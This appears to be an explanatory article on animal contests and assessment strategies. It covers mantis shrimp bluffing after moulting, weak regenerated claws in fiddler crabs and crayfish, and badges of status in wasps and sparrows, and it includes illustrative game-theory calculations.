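Researchers also disagree about how much an animal must work out to assess a rival. In the 1890s, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that one should not explain an animal's behaviour by a complex mental process if a simpler one is enough. Elwood and Arnott applied this rule to animal fights in 2012, arguing that researchers should not assume an animal compares itself with its rival if a simpler process, such as responding to its own exhaustion, would explain its behaviour.

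Fawcett and Mowles (2013) replied with *Assessments of fighting ability need not be cognitively complex*. A simple example shows how the title could be true. Suppose an animal's readiness to stay starts at 10, which reflects its own strength, and drops each time its rival displays. The animal leaves when its readiness reaches zero. If each display lowers readiness by 2, the animal leaves after five displays. If a stronger rival's displays lower it by 5 each, the animal leaves after two. How long it stays depends on both animals' strength, although it never calculates the difference between them.

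This rule uses the same arithmetic as cumulative assessment, except that the displays do no harm. It counts as mutual assessment if the term means only that the decision uses information about both animals, but not if the animal must estimate the difference between them. The cricket experiments are similarly hard to classify, because their version of the cumulative model adds up the rival's actions as the cricket perceives them, and a cricket can perceive a threat that does it no damage.

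Leaving before it suffers much harm matters more to the loser than explicitly comparing itself with its opponent. A simple mechanism could make the loser leave early enough, as long as the mechanism responds to signals of strength as well as to damage.

Chapin, Peixoto and Briffa (2019), in *Further mismeasures of animal contests*, argue against sorting species into users of self-assessment and users of mutual assessment. They propose a spectrum. At one end, animals use only information about themselves, and at the other, they use only information about their opponents. Mutual assessment is the midpoint. One way to picture this is to suppose that an animal's willingness to stay depends on

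wS − (1 − w)R,

where S is its own strength, R is its rival's, and w is the weight it gives to its own. At w = 1, the animal considers only itself. At w = 0, it considers only its opponent. At w = 0.75, a change in its own strength affects its decision three times as much as an equal change in its rival's.

According to Chapin and colleagues, each individual has its own strategy, which can change between contests or during one. For example, an animal may give more weight to its opponent when it has a good opportunity to gather information.

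The spectrum can describe species that fit neither category well, but it is harder to refute because many combinations of results would correspond to some value of w. It also leaves the problem of inflicted damage unsolved. If a strong rival drives the loser to its limit sooner, a researcher who estimates w from contest lengths will find that the rival's strength matters, even if the loser has no information about it.

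Haluts, Jordan and Gov (2023), in *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics*, reproduce a similar range of strategies, including self-assessment and mutual assessment, in a model of how rivals move. Each simulated animal moves towards or away from its rival as if a physical force acted on it. Attraction represents the animal's readiness to escalate, and repulsion represents how intimidating it finds the rival. The strategies differ in how these forces depend on each animal's strength.

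Researchers could estimate the forces from recordings of real animals' movements, which are easier to measure than fighting ability. Haluts and colleagues showed that the method works on 30 simulated contests, where they already knew the correct forces. They say that experiments have rarely produced more than anecdotal evidence favoring one class of contest model over another.

### Surveys across species

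Two surveys have combined results from many species to find the most common rules. Pinto and colleagues (2019), in *All by myself?*, gathered correlations between contest length and traits that indicate fighting ability. Contests between randomly paired rivals lasted longer when the loser was stronger, but the winner's strength had no consistent effect. When researchers had matched rivals for strength, stronger pairs fought longer. Both results suggest self-assessment, as the same patterns did in jumping spiders.

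Pinto and colleagues concluded that most species follow the rules of a war of attrition. The pattern was similar whether or not a species fights with physical contact, and closely related species were not especially alike. In most species, however, behaviour during contests was inconsistent with the assumptions of war-of-attrition models. The survey is therefore better evidence about what affects the length of a contest than about what the animals are doing during it.

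Massote and colleagues used the survey's data to ask whether the harm done by fighting explains the differences between species. They started with 174 results and removed most, mainly because the traits involved did not affect who won. A search for newer studies added eight results, for a total of 80, half for losers and half for winners. In 22 of the 36 species, rivals used weapons on each other, and Massote and colleagues classed these contests as high-cost. In the other 14, rivals either fought without weapons or did not touch.

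In the species with weapons, contests lasted longer when the loser was stronger, while the winner's strength had no consistent effect. This is the pattern expected from self-assessment, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. In the other 14 species, neither animal's strength had a clear average effect on contest length. Five of these species seemed to use self-assessment, five mutual assessment, and four fitted neither.

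The result for species with weapons is also unexpected under cumulative assessment. A stronger winner should harm its opponent faster with its weapons, so contests should end sooner. Massote and colleagues suggest that animals with larger weapons may also withstand them better. In fiddler crabs, for example, males with more forceful claws also have a stronger covering on the part of the claw that rivals usually grip. If strong animals are both more dangerous and harder to hurt, the winner's advantage may have less effect on how long the loser lasts.

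Massote and colleagues also suggested that dangerous fights evolve where a defeated animal has little chance to reproduce. This explanation fits some male fig wasps. Damselflies, in contrast, have no weapons, and in some species a defeated male can find another territory or use a different mating tactic. To test the explanation, researchers would need to compare how many offspring winners and losers produce over their lifetimes, and they do not yet have those data for suitable species.

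Animals may also be unable to gather information about a rival once they are fighting at close quarters. In some species, rivals appear to use mutual assessment while they display and self-assessment once they use their weapons. A survey of contest lengths could miss that change. If two animals display for 10 seconds and then wrestle for 5 minutes, the wrestling makes up almost all of the total length.

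This might explain why the surveys seem to conflict with the Oxford University Press summary, according to which most species begin contests with some mutual assessment. The same summary suggests that the cumulative model describes only the escalated stage of fighting, and only in some species.

Massote and colleagues' method has other weaknesses. It uses weapons as a stand-in for harm, and it relies on escalation between phases to distinguish mutual from cumulative assessment, although escalation can occur under both. Contests escalated this way in 20 of the 22 species with weapons and in 10 of the other 14, even though contest lengths in the species with weapons mostly suggested self-assessment. Some species that seemed to use mutual assessment may therefore have been wearing their rivals down.

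Averages may also hide large differences. Sampling error does not account for about 87 per cent of the variation among the 80 results. Most of that variation came from differences between samples, and neither species nor evolutionary relationships explained it. This lends some support to Chapin and colleagues' view that a species need not have one fixed strategy, although differences in study methods could also contribute to the variation.

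### Fights between groups of mongooses

*Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests* (Rayner, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' common assumption that groups compare their strength before they fight. It used records of 633 contests over 21 years in Queen Elizabeth National Park, Uganda. Banded mongooses live in groups of about 10 to 30 adults, and the groups fight over territory, food and access to females. These fights cause at least 10 per cent of adult deaths and 20 per cent of infant deaths with a known cause.

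A contest between mongoose groups may end after war cries and a chase, or escalate to biting and wrestling. Groups with more adult males are more likely to win, as are groups whose oldest male is older. Numbers are a large advantage because several mongooses can surround and attack an isolated opponent.

Rayner and colleagues had no data on how long contests lasted, so they used escalation to physical fighting as a measure of cost. Three researchers read the field notes and judged that 230 contests had become physical and 280 had not, but they could not tell for the other 123. The main analysis covered the 253 contests with sufficiently reliable and complete records.

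Contests were more likely to become physical when the losing group had more adult males. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of males raised the odds by about 68 per cent. The same increase in the winning group raised the odds by about 27 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. If losers had compared the two groups, a larger winning group should have made a physical fight less likely. The age of the oldest male had no detectable effect for either group.

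Rayner and colleagues had expected mutual assessment. To explain the result, they suggest that mongooses have a long time to learn their own group's strength, including through play fighting, but only a short time to assess a rival group before a clash. Judging the strength of several unfamiliar animals may also be difficult.

The results are fairly strong evidence against mutual assessment, since they are consistent with at most a small negative effect of the winning group's size. They are weaker evidence that the losing group's size matters more than the winning group's, because the uncertainty ranges for the two effects overlap considerably. It is also possible that no assessment is involved, and that having more males on either side simply raises the chance that one of them attacks.

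Rayner and colleagues also modelled a related possibility, in which one bold individual starts a fight and the rest of its group follows, and still found support for self-assessment. But their records did not show which group had escalated each contest. The researchers treated every physical fight as a decision by both groups, although the losing group may sometimes have had little choice.

The mongooses' fights also do not fit the original self-assessment models, which assume that rivals never touch and that contests wear them down gradually. Rayner and colleagues cite research that found departures from such assumptions in 34 of 36 species that seemed to use self-assessment. Cumulative assessment allows for injuries, but it also predicts that stronger winners will shorten contests, and neither survey found this to be a general pattern. Rayner and colleagues call for more realistic assessment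 models, including some designed for groups, whose members may differ in what they know and how willing they are to fight.

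## Mantis shrimps: threats from animals too weak to fight

Mantis shrimps, or stomatopods, are marine crustaceans that can threaten a rival before either animal strikes. Some of these threats come from animals that cannot safely strike at all. The species in the bluffing studies are about five centimetres long and live in holes in rock and coral. They smash snails and crabs with a pair of club-like limbs, and both sexes also use these limbs to defend their holes against rivals. The force of a strike can exceed a thousand times the animal's weight, according to Green (2018), *The Behavior and Energetics of Ritualized Weapon Use in Mantis Shrimp (Stomatopoda)*.

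A resident can try to drive off an intruder with a display called the meral spread. The resident raises the front of its body and holds its clubs out to the sides, exposing a coloured spot on each limb. The display is usually a good guide to aggression. For example, females guarding eggs defend their burrows more aggressively and also display more often, according to Stomatopod Biology's *Deception in Stomatopods*, a page on a hobbyist website.

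The display is a poor guide to fighting ability just after a moult. A mantis shrimp has to shed its hard covering to grow, and the new one is soft for four to ten days. During that time the animal cannot harm a hard-shelled rival and would badly injure itself if it tried.

### How newly moulted animals defend a burrow

Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell published the first experiment on these threats in 1983. They let a resident settle in the only cavity in a 30-centimetre arena and then added a hard-shelled intruder. Some residents had just moulted, and the others had hard shells. According to a student's summary of the experiment (Mykietiak 2010, in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*), newly moulted residents threatened the intruder in 15 of 17 trials (88 per cent). Hard-shelled residents did so in only 4 of 19 (21 per cent), because they tended to attack instead.

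Stomatopod Biology reports that threats from newly moulted residents often deterred intruders that could easily have evicted or killed them. Residents that did not threaten were much more likely to be injured and driven out.

The threat may not explain all of this difference. Newly moulted residents mostly threatened intruders their own size or smaller and commonly abandoned the burrow to much larger ones, so the residents that threatened tended to face easier opponents. Green notes that a second study by Eldridge Adams and Caldwell, published in 1990, also found that the numbers of threats and strikes varied with the rival's size. A fair test of the threat would compare residents that threatened with residents that did not, when both faced intruders of the same relative size.

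When intruders attacked despite the threat, the newly moulted residents in the 1983 experiment always fled, so their threats are hard to explain as honest signals of motivation. A soft animal has a strong reason to keep its burrow, because it would be exposed to predators outside. But these residents fled from the first attack, so they were bluffing about their readiness to fight as well as their strength.

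A failed bluff is more dangerous than leaving at once, because the intruder may injure or kill the resident. A soft resident may still do better by threatening. Suppose that losing the burrow does it 30 units of harm and an attack adds 10. If it leaves, it loses 30 units. If it threatens, it loses 40 when the threat fails and nothing when the threat works, so threatening is better if it works more than a quarter of the time. If losing the burrow did only 10 units of harm, the threat would have to work more than half the time. The same reasoning could explain why soft residents leave when the intruder is much larger, since a threat is then unlikely to work.

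### Why intruders take threats seriously

An intruder that cannot tell whether a resident is soft may do best to leave when threatened, provided that enough of the animals that threaten can fight. Some bluffing may therefore last. Many biologists thought that widespread bluffing within a species could not, because if weak animals threatened freely, rivals would stop responding to threats and no animal would gain by making them.

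Suppose one resident in 20 has just moulted, and residents threaten as often as in Steger and Caldwell's experiment. Out of 1,000 residents, about 44 soft ones and 200 hard ones would threaten, so 18 per cent of the threats would be bluffs. Residents that threatened would be more likely to be soft than residents overall, of which 5 per cent are soft, but most threats would still come from hard animals.

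Whether the intruder should attack depends on the stakes. If the burrow is worth 10 units and losing a fight does 20 units of harm, then by the hawk-dove calculation with unequal odds, the intruder should attack only if its chance of winning is better than two-thirds. Suppose it always beats a soft, newly moulted resident and beats a hard one half the time. Its chance against a resident that threatens is then about 59 per cent, so it should leave. It should attack a threatening resident only if more than about 11 per cent of all residents had just moulted. These figures are only illustrative, because Steger and Caldwell's samples were small and animals in the wild may threaten at different rates.

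An intruder may also have met the resident before. *Individual Recognition and Suppression of Aggression Against Former Mates in Gonodactylus Bredini* describes laboratory tests in which intruders recognised former opponents by smell and used their past encounters to decide whether to fight. A resident that beat a rival before moulting might therefore find it easier to bluff that rival afterwards.

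### The handicap principle and conventional signals

Animals can be weak for reasons other than a recent moult, and any weak animal might gain by passing for a strong one. *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?* (Hurd, 1997) compares explanations of what could stop them. One is Zahavi's handicap principle of 1975, which Alan Grafen modelled mathematically in 1990. It holds that producing the signal is wasteful, and that weak animals would lose more through this waste than they would gain from the signal. Suppose an animal gains 5 if its rivals take it to be strong. If producing the signal loses a strong animal 2 and a weak one 8, the strong animal gains 3 overall and the weak one loses 3, so only strong animals signal.

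The meral spread does not fit this explanation well. Soft animals used the display more often than hard ones did, so the effort of holding out the limbs evidently does not stop them.

A conventional signal takes so little effort that any animal can produce it. If it stays honest, that is because of how rivals respond. Magnus Enquist showed in 1985 how this could work, and Hurd built on his model. In the model, two animals compete for a resource, and each knows its own strength but not its rival's. Each simultaneously gives one of two displays. Each then attacks, flees, or pauses before attacking, which gives the rival time to escape.

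Under the honest rule, strong animals give one display and weak animals give the other. An animal attacks a rival that gives the same display. If the displays differ, the weak animal flees, and the strong one pauses to let it go. A weak animal that gives the strong display scares off other weak animals and takes the resource without a fight. But a strong rival treats it as an equal and attacks at once, so the bluffer gets hurt even if it tries to flee.

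A simplified version gives the condition for honesty. Let p be the share of rivals that are strong, V the value of the resource, and C the average harm to each animal when two weak ones fight. A weak animal that signals honestly escapes from strong rivals unhurt and averages V/2 − C against weak ones. A bluffer gains V from each weak rival and loses D to each strong one. Their average payoffs are

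honest: (1 − p)(V/2 − C)

bluffer: (1 − p)V − pD.

Honesty is therefore the better rule for a weak animal when

pD > (1 − p)(V/2 + C).

With V = 10 and C = 2, the harm from a strong rival has to exceed the following values.

| Share of rivals that are strong | Harm needed to deter bluffing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 63 |
| 0.05 | 133 |

If half of all rivals are strong (p = 0.5), an attack can deter bluffing even if it does less harm than the resource is worth. If only one in ten is strong, bluffers are rarely attacked, so an attack must do more than six times as much harm as the resource is worth. Hurd's model has equal numbers of strong and weak animals, and its condition for honesty matches this one at p = 0.5.

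A newly moulted animal cannot win even against another weak animal, so it gets nothing from either kind of rival if it signals honestly. It therefore has more to gain by bluffing than the weak animals in this game. The condition for honesty becomes pD > (1 − p)V, so D must exceed 10 at p = 0.5 and 90 at p = 0.1. The danger that keeps an ordinary weak animal honest may therefore not stop a newly moulted one from bluffing.

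Hurd also asked what happens when giving one of the displays lowers an animal's payoff, and got the opposite of what the handicap principle predicts. Suppose V = 10, C = 2 for fights between equals, D = 11 and p = 0.5, and a strong animal suffers 1 unit of harm when it beats a weak one. A strong animal that shows its strength averages 6.5, minus any loss from the display itself. It would average 6 if it gave the weak display and then attacked, so it stops using the strong display once that display lowers its payoff by more than 0.5.

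A weak animal gains more by showing its weakness, averaging 1.5 if it signals honestly and −0.5 if it bluffs. It would therefore keep using the weak display even if doing so lowered its average by almost 2. Strong animals have less need to avoid fights because they can win them. In this model, then, a display that substantially lowers the signaler's average can be stable only as a sign of weakness. The result applies when both animals signal at once and value the resource equally, but neither condition may hold when a resident defends its burrow.

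### How some bluffing can persist

In a 1995 model of mantis shrimp contests, Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons showed that threats can remain effective even though some are false. In the model, one animal chooses whether to threaten, and its rival then chooses how to respond. Each knows its own strength but not the other's. According to a University of Rochester news release, Adams, who studied the animals in Panama, watched hundreds of confrontations and found that the strongest and the weakest both threatened.

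The model assumes that a threat harms the animal making it only if the rival attacks. Hurd calls this a vulnerability handicap, because the harm depends on both the signal and the rival's reaction. Mantis shrimps make themselves vulnerable in this way because, according to Green, they cannot strike while holding the meral spread.

A simplified example shows how this cost can lead the weakest and strongest residents to threaten while those in between do not. Suppose strengths range evenly from 0 to 1, the stronger animal always wins, and the burrow is worth 10. The winner of a fight loses 2, and a beaten intruder loses 8. A beaten resident loses more the weaker it is, from 5 at a strength of 0.3 to 8 at 0.04 and 10 at 0.02. It loses another 7 if it had threatened the intruder. Intruders stronger than 0.5 attack a resident that does not threaten, but only those stronger than 0.64 attack one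 that does. A threat therefore deters 14 per cent of all intruders.

| Resident's strength | Average gain from driving off intruders | Average extra loss from being caught in the display | Net effect of threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.80 | 2.52 | +0.28 |
| 0.30 | 2.10 | 2.52 | −0.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 1.40 | −1.12 |
| 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.14 | +0.14 |

The weakest resident gains a lot by deterring intruders, because it would lose its burrow and suffer serious harm if any of them attacked. The resident with a strength of 0.8 would have beaten those intruders anyway, so a threat saves it only the small loss from winning a fight, and a fifth of intruders are strong enough to beat it while it is vulnerable. The strongest resident also saves little, but almost no intruder can beat it.

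In this example, residents with strength below 0.04 or above 0.96 threaten, so half of all threats are bluffs. An intruder of medium strength that attacks a threatening resident gains 8 if the resident is bluffing and loses 8 if it is not, so on average it neither gains nor loses. If bluffs became more common, more intruders would attack and bluffing would stop being worthwhile. If bluffs became rarer, fewer intruders would attack and more weak residents would gain by bluffing.

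Adams compares the situation to draw poker, where a player with a weak hand can do best by raising the stakes, because the other player cannot see the hand. The model shows that a stable population can include bluffers, but not that real mantis shrimps bluff for this reason. Steger and Caldwell compared soft residents with hard ones, so their results cannot show whether animals of intermediate strength threaten less than the strongest ones do. Hurd also objected that models in which only one animal signals omit the exchange of signals typical of aggression.

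### Exchanging blows

Threats seem to settle very few contests between hard-shelled animals of the same size. Green and Patek (2015), in *Contests with deadly weapons*, studied *Neogonodactylus bredini*, which Adams had watched under its older name, *Gonodactylus bredini*. They expected most contests to end with a display and few to lead to strikes. They matched 34 pairs by sex and body length, gave one animal in each pair three to six hours to settle in an artificial burrow, and then let the other approach.

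Green reports that 33 of the 34 contests led to strikes, including 17 of the 18 in which an animal had used the meral spread. But the strikes were much less dangerous than they might have been, because an animal about to be hit coils its armoured tailplate, or telson, in front of its body, and 214 of the 227 strikes landed there. Green and Patek named this exchange telson sparring.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the success of bluffing, because the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable. Soft residents often threatened intruders smaller than themselves, whereas Green and Patek's rivals were closely matched. Either rival could give the display in Green and Patek's contests, and the one that gave it may then have struck first. The figure of 17 contests out of 18 therefore doesn't measure how often intruders ignored a resident's threat, and it doesn't show that threats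 are of little use to a soft animal.

The display also conveyed little about how hard an animal could hit. Green and Patek measured three parts of the striking limb that are visible during the meral spread, and the best predictor explained only 5.9 per cent of the variation in strike force. Studies of the coloured spots in a related species, *Neogonodactylus oerstedii*, have had mixed results. *Multimodal signals* found that the colour was only weakly related to body length and not related to body condition. However, *Visual signaling, chemical cues and camouflage in a stomatopod crustacean*, a Tufts University thesis, found that animals with darker spots were better fighters. When researchers lightened an animal's spots, its opponent coiled more often. The display may contain some honest information about strength, even though soft animals can use it to bluff.

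### Do sparring animals assess each other?

In *Mutual assessment during ritualized fighting in mantis shrimp (Stomatopoda)*, Green and Patek (2018) tested whether the animals compare themselves with their rivals. They analysed the size-matched contests in more detail and added 35 contests between randomly paired animals. Body mass was the best measure of RHP, but holding the burrow was also a large advantage. In the random pairs, an intruder had to outweigh the resident by 0.51 grams, about half the average body mass, to have an even chance of winning.

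In the random pairs, contests were shorter when the winner was heavier. Green explains that this counts against pure self-assessment. But the effect appeared mainly when the winner already held the burrow, and the statistical model that included it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in contest length.

A heavy winner could also have shortened the contest by wearing its rival down, as in the cumulative assessment model. Under one set of published criteria, heavier size-matched pairs should fight longer if assessment is cumulative, but not if it is mutual. Green and Patek found no relationship between weight and contest length in their size-matched pairs, but with only 29 contests they could have missed a modest one. Fawcett and Mowles also argue that cumulative assessment need not produce such a relationship.

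Green and Patek therefore also studied the order of events. They classified the animals' actions into 14 behaviours and counted how often each followed another. They then compared these counts with those from 10,000 random shuffles of the behaviours to find which sequences were more common than expected by chance. Contests usually went from watching or approaching, to displaying or flicking the antennae, to sparring, and then to retreat. Once sparring began, the animals rarely went back to earlier behaviours. Sparring made up 64 per cent of behaviour in size-matched contests and 38 per cent in randomly paired ones.

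This evidence fits the sequential assessment model but does not fully exclude cumulative assessment, under which fights can also escalate. Green and Patek acknowledge that rivals may use mutual assessment over the whole contest but cumulative assessment while they spar. They saw no obvious injuries from strikes, but exhaustion could still wear down an uninjured animal.

### What a blow reveals

Sparring may provide information that neither animal could get from a display. A resident's burrow hides much of its body, so its size is hard to judge by eye. In *Neogonodactylus wennerae*, a close relative, a heavier animal's tailplate absorbs more of a blow's energy, and the energy returned to the striker varies with the size of the animal it hits. A striker might therefore be able to judge its rival's mass from the rebound. Green proposes this as one possible function of sparring, but nobody has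 shown that the animals use the information.

Repeated strikes may also test endurance. Winners of the size-matched contests struck about one more time than losers on average, but their hardest strikes, measured separately, were no more forceful. Green used high-speed video and a mathematical model to calculate the energy of sparring strikes, and found that larger animals put proportionally more energy into each one. If strikes are tiring, an animal that can keep delivering them is probably in good condition. But a difference of one strike is weak evidence that winners have more endurance, because if rivals take turns and the loser retreats after being hit, the winner will have struck one more time than the loser even if the two are equally fit.

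A newly moulted animal would struggle to fake this test. It can hold out its limbs as others do, but it cannot deliver a hard blow, and its soft tailplate would presumably give it little protection from one. In being hard to fake, sparring resembles an index signal, such as the deep croak of a large toad. Sparring also carries risks that a display does not. In two of the size-matched contests, the winner stabbed the loser as it retreated.

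However, the number of strikes depends on how much an animal wants the burrow as well as on its strength. The University of Exeter (2020) describes an experiment in which residents won 69 per cent of fights. Intruders won 67 per cent when the burrow was slightly smaller than their ideal size, but only 13 per cent when it was much too small or much too large. Intruders that won had usually struck first and more often. An animal that receives many strikes may therefore be facing a stronger rival or one that has more use for the burrow.

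## Fiddler crabs, crayfish and sparrows: weapons and badges that mislead

A mantis shrimp that bluffs after a moult can fight again within days. Other animals overstate their strength for much longer, because the misleading feature is part of the body. Male fiddler crabs are the best-studied case. These small crabs live in burrows on tidal mudflats, and each male has one enlarged claw that can make up 40 per cent of his weight. He waves it to attract females and fights other males with it over burrows.

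The size of a male's original claw helps predict whether he will win. Jennions and Backwell (1996), in *Residency and size affect fight duration and outcome in the fiddler crab*, moved 82 male *Uca annulipes* away from their burrows on a South African mudflat and watched each one fight a burrow owner. Owners won 70 per cent of the fights, but 22 of the 25 intruders that won had larger claws than the owners. The fights began with pushing and grappling instead of building up gradually, so Jennions and Backwell suggested that the crabs may judge each other by eye first and then fight all out.

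A male fiddler crab sometimes sheds his large claw to escape a predator, or loses it in a fight or a difficult moult. He then grows another of about the same length. Backwell, Christy and colleagues reported in *Dishonest signalling in a fiddler crab* (2000) that the new claw is lighter than an original of the same length, takes less effort to wave and is a less effective weapon. The difference persists through all later moults.

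Regenerated claws are common in some species. Between 16 and 44 per cent of male *U. annulipes* have one, according to Reaney, Milner and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of claw regeneration on territory ownership and mating success*. They found that only 20 of 269 male *U. mjoebergi* (7.4 per cent) had one near Darwin, Australia. The share was 3.9 per cent among small males and 10.7 per cent among large ones, perhaps because large males are older and have had more time to lose a claw.

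### How weak a regenerated claw is

Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008), in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits*, had 86 male *U. mjoebergi* pinch a force sensor. Regenerated claws closed with less force than original claws of the same length. The fitted equations imply that a male 10 millimetres wide with a 17-millimetre claw pinches with about 1.16 newtons if the claw is original and 0.88 newtons, about a quarter less, if it is regenerated. Individual males vary a lot, however, and claw length and body width together accounted for only 39 per cent of the variation in force among original claws and 26 per cent among regenerated ones.

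Lailvaux and colleagues also tested whether claw length predicts force among males of the same body size. It did for original claws, but the relationship was not statistically significant for regenerated ones. The estimated effect for regenerated claws was still about two-thirds as large, and the sample was smaller, so their length may give some information about their strength.

In another test, the researchers glued a thread to each crab, let it enter an artificial burrow and measured the force needed to pull it out. Males with regenerated claws held on as firmly as males with original claws. A rival that mistakes a regenerated claw for an original will therefore overestimate how hard the owner can pinch but not, on average, how hard he is to pull from his burrow.

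Bywater, Seebacher and Wilson, in *Building a dishonest signal*, investigated why regenerated claws are weaker in a third species, *U. vomeris*. Regenerated claws contained less muscle than original claws of the same size, and they produced less force for the same amount of muscle. This is partly because the movable finger of a regenerated claw is longer and thinner, which reduces its leverage. The force at the tip depends on the finger's height at the hinge divided by its length. If that ratio falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the same muscle produces a quarter less force at the tip.

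### When the deception fails

Male *U. mjoebergi* apparently do not recognise a rival's regenerated claw, even though its slender finger, unlike the muscle inside the shell, is visible. Reaney and colleagues watched marked burrows for half an hour each. Wandering males challenged 28 of 77 owners with regenerated claws (36 per cent) and 27 of 86 with original claws (31 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Females did not avoid regenerated claws either, approaching 11 of the 77 males that had them and only 3 of the other 86.

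The weakness shows up in some fights. Lailvaux and colleagues recorded how often burrow owners won against intruders, with these results.

| Owner's claw | Intruder's claw | Fights won by the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 92 of 98 (94%) |
| Original | Regenerated | 38 of 44 (86%) |
| Regenerated | Original | 24 of 34 (71%) |

Intruders with regenerated claws did at least as well as intruders with original claws when the owner had its original claw. Owners with regenerated claws lost to intruders with original claws nearly five times as often as owners with original claws did, though they still won most of their fights.

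Lailvaux and colleagues explain this by who chooses the opponent. An intruder picks an owner whose claw is about as long as his own. A male with a regenerated claw tends to have a larger body than a male with an original claw of the same length, so as an intruder he tends to fight smaller opponents. As an owner, he has to face whoever arrives. This explanation is incomplete because his challengers also choose by claw length, so he should tend to be larger than they are too. It may matter more that he can decline a fight when he is the intruder.

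Reaney and colleagues found that males with regenerated claws tend to avoid fights with other males. They released 44 pairs of males with claws of similar size, one regenerated and one original in each pair. Of the males with original claws, 30 took a burrow from another male, compared with 18 of those with regenerated claws. The other 26 males with regenerated claws evicted a female or found an empty burrow. Males with regenerated claws took about 7 minutes to find a home and those with original claws about 6, but the difference was not significant.

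However, they did not keep their burrows as long. In 20 of 27 pairs of neighbours, the male with the regenerated claw left first. Reaney and colleagues saw 33 males obtain a mate, and none had a regenerated claw. They suggest that males with regenerated claws end up with poorer burrows, which females reject. The mating result could be due to chance, because if 7.4 per cent of males have regenerated claws, a sample of 33 would contain none about 8 per cent of the time. In *U. annulipes*, Backwell and colleagues found that males with regenerated claws fought less well but had no disadvantage in mating.

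### Slender crayfish

Male slender crayfish (*Cherax dispar*), an Australian freshwater species, can have large, weak claws even if they have never lost one. *Dishonest Signals of Strength in Male Slender Crayfish* (Wilson, Angilletta and colleagues, 2007) compared claw size, claw force and dominance. Milius reported in Science News that the male with the larger claws usually made his rival flee, but that the largest claws did not necessarily pinch hardest.

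*Costs and benefits of increased weapon size differ*, a later paper on the same species, reports that most disputes end before a physical fight, that only males with closely matched claws go on to fight, and that the male with the stronger claws then wins. If one encounter in ten were between closely matched males, claw strength could decide at most that tenth, and a male would gain more from a larger claw than from a stronger one that took the same energy to grow. Lailvaux and colleagues suggest that males do put their energy into claw size at the expense of good muscle.

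Candice Bywater, Michael Angilletta and Robbie Wilson reported in 2008 that a female crayfish's claw size reliably indicates both her strength and her dominance. Walter, Van Uitregt and Wilson point out in *Social control of unreliable signals of strength in male but not female crayfish* that the shell hides the claw muscles, which makes a rival's strength hard to judge by eye. This makes deception possible, but the shell hides the muscles of both sexes, so it cannot alone explain why only the males' claws are misleading. Males must also have more to gain from deception or less to lose.

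### Why receivers accept an unreliable cue

*It's costly to be honest*, a conference abstract on crayfish and crabs, notes that competitors cannot judge a rival's claw strength accurately without physical contact, which may be very costly. Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, built a general argument around this kind of cost. Earlier theories had focused on the sender's costs, but they pointed out that the receiver often bears a cost too. A red deer stag, for instance, can draw out a rival's full roaring rate only by roaring hard himself, and a female bird that judges males by the number of songs they know has to spend time listening.

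When the time, energy and risk of assessing a reliable signal outweigh the value of the extra information, the receiver does better to use a less reliable signal that is easier to assess. Weak animals can then benefit by displaying that signal. Receivers can still test a rival now and then, which Dawkins and Guilford call probing, but probing also takes time and energy and may lead to injury.

A simple calculation shows when a test is worthwhile. Suppose that a receiver would otherwise give way to any rival with an impressive claw. Let q be the share of those rivals that are actually weak, V the gain from exposing one, and k the average cost of a test, including the harm from challenging a rival that turns out to be strong. Testing pays if

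qV > k.

If V = 10 and 7.4 per cent of impressive claws are weak, as in a population like the one near Darwin, a test is worthwhile only if the receiver loses less than 0.74 by testing. If 44 per cent are weak, that limit rises to 4.4. Receivers should therefore ignore rare deception and start testing when it becomes common.

The value of the resource should matter too. Dawkins and Guilford cite a finding by the biologist Sievert Rohwer that birds were more likely to respect a rival's plumage markings when food was scattered than when it was concentrated. A concentrated supply is worth more to whichever bird controls it, so V is higher and testing a rival is more likely to be worthwhile.

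Animals that know each other, such as hens, can rely on the results of earlier fights instead of testing each other again. With strangers, an animal may generalise from past opponents. A bird that has repeatedly lost to rivals with a certain plumage may learn to avoid all birds that have it, which benefits weak birds with the same plumage. Harmless insects benefit similarly when they share the colours of distasteful insects that predators avoid.

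Dawkins and Guilford concluded that dishonest signals would be widespread, but they did not estimate how widespread. Fiddler crabs only partly fit their argument, which concerns conventional signals that any animal can produce with little effort, whereas a claw is a heavy weapon. The receiver's problem still applies to the crabs, because a rival can see a claw's length at no risk but has to fight to learn its strength.

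### Badges of status

A badge of status is a marking, such as a patch of dark feathers, that is supposed to indicate an animal's rank or fighting ability. It is closer to a conventional signal than a claw is. If a weak animal can grow the marking as easily as a strong one, something else has to deter it from cheating. In the conventional signalling game, the deterrent is the danger of attack by a strong rival. Dawkins and Guilford cite studies of several bird species in which dominant birds attacked birds with high-status markings more than those with low-status ones. Honest birds with high-status markings would be attacked too, so the attacks deter cheating only if weak birds suffer more from them.

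The paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* provided a more direct test. Females have variable black markings on their faces, and Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale proposed in 2004 that these are a badge of status. They altered the markings of some wasps and staged contests between strangers. Winners were considerably more aggressive toward losers with altered faces than toward control wasps. This suggests that winners punish a misleading face, although they can do so only after finding out that the rival is weaker than it looks. Several later studies have challenged the idea that the markings are a badge and raised doubts about how general the result is, according to *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias* (Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2018).

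Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues mainly studied the most famous badge, the black bib on the throat and chest of male house sparrows. A 2007 meta-analysis had found a medium-to-large link between bib size and dominance, but it included only nine small studies. Their meta-analysis combined 13 published studies with six unpublished datasets, which covered 414 males. Where they had the original records, they recalculated the birds' ranks using the same method.

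The average correlation between bib size and rank was about 0.23, with a 95 per cent credible interval from roughly zero to 0.42. At 0.23, bib size would account for about 5 per cent of the variation in rank. The season, the mix of sexes in the group and the type of interaction recorded did not explain why results differed between studies.

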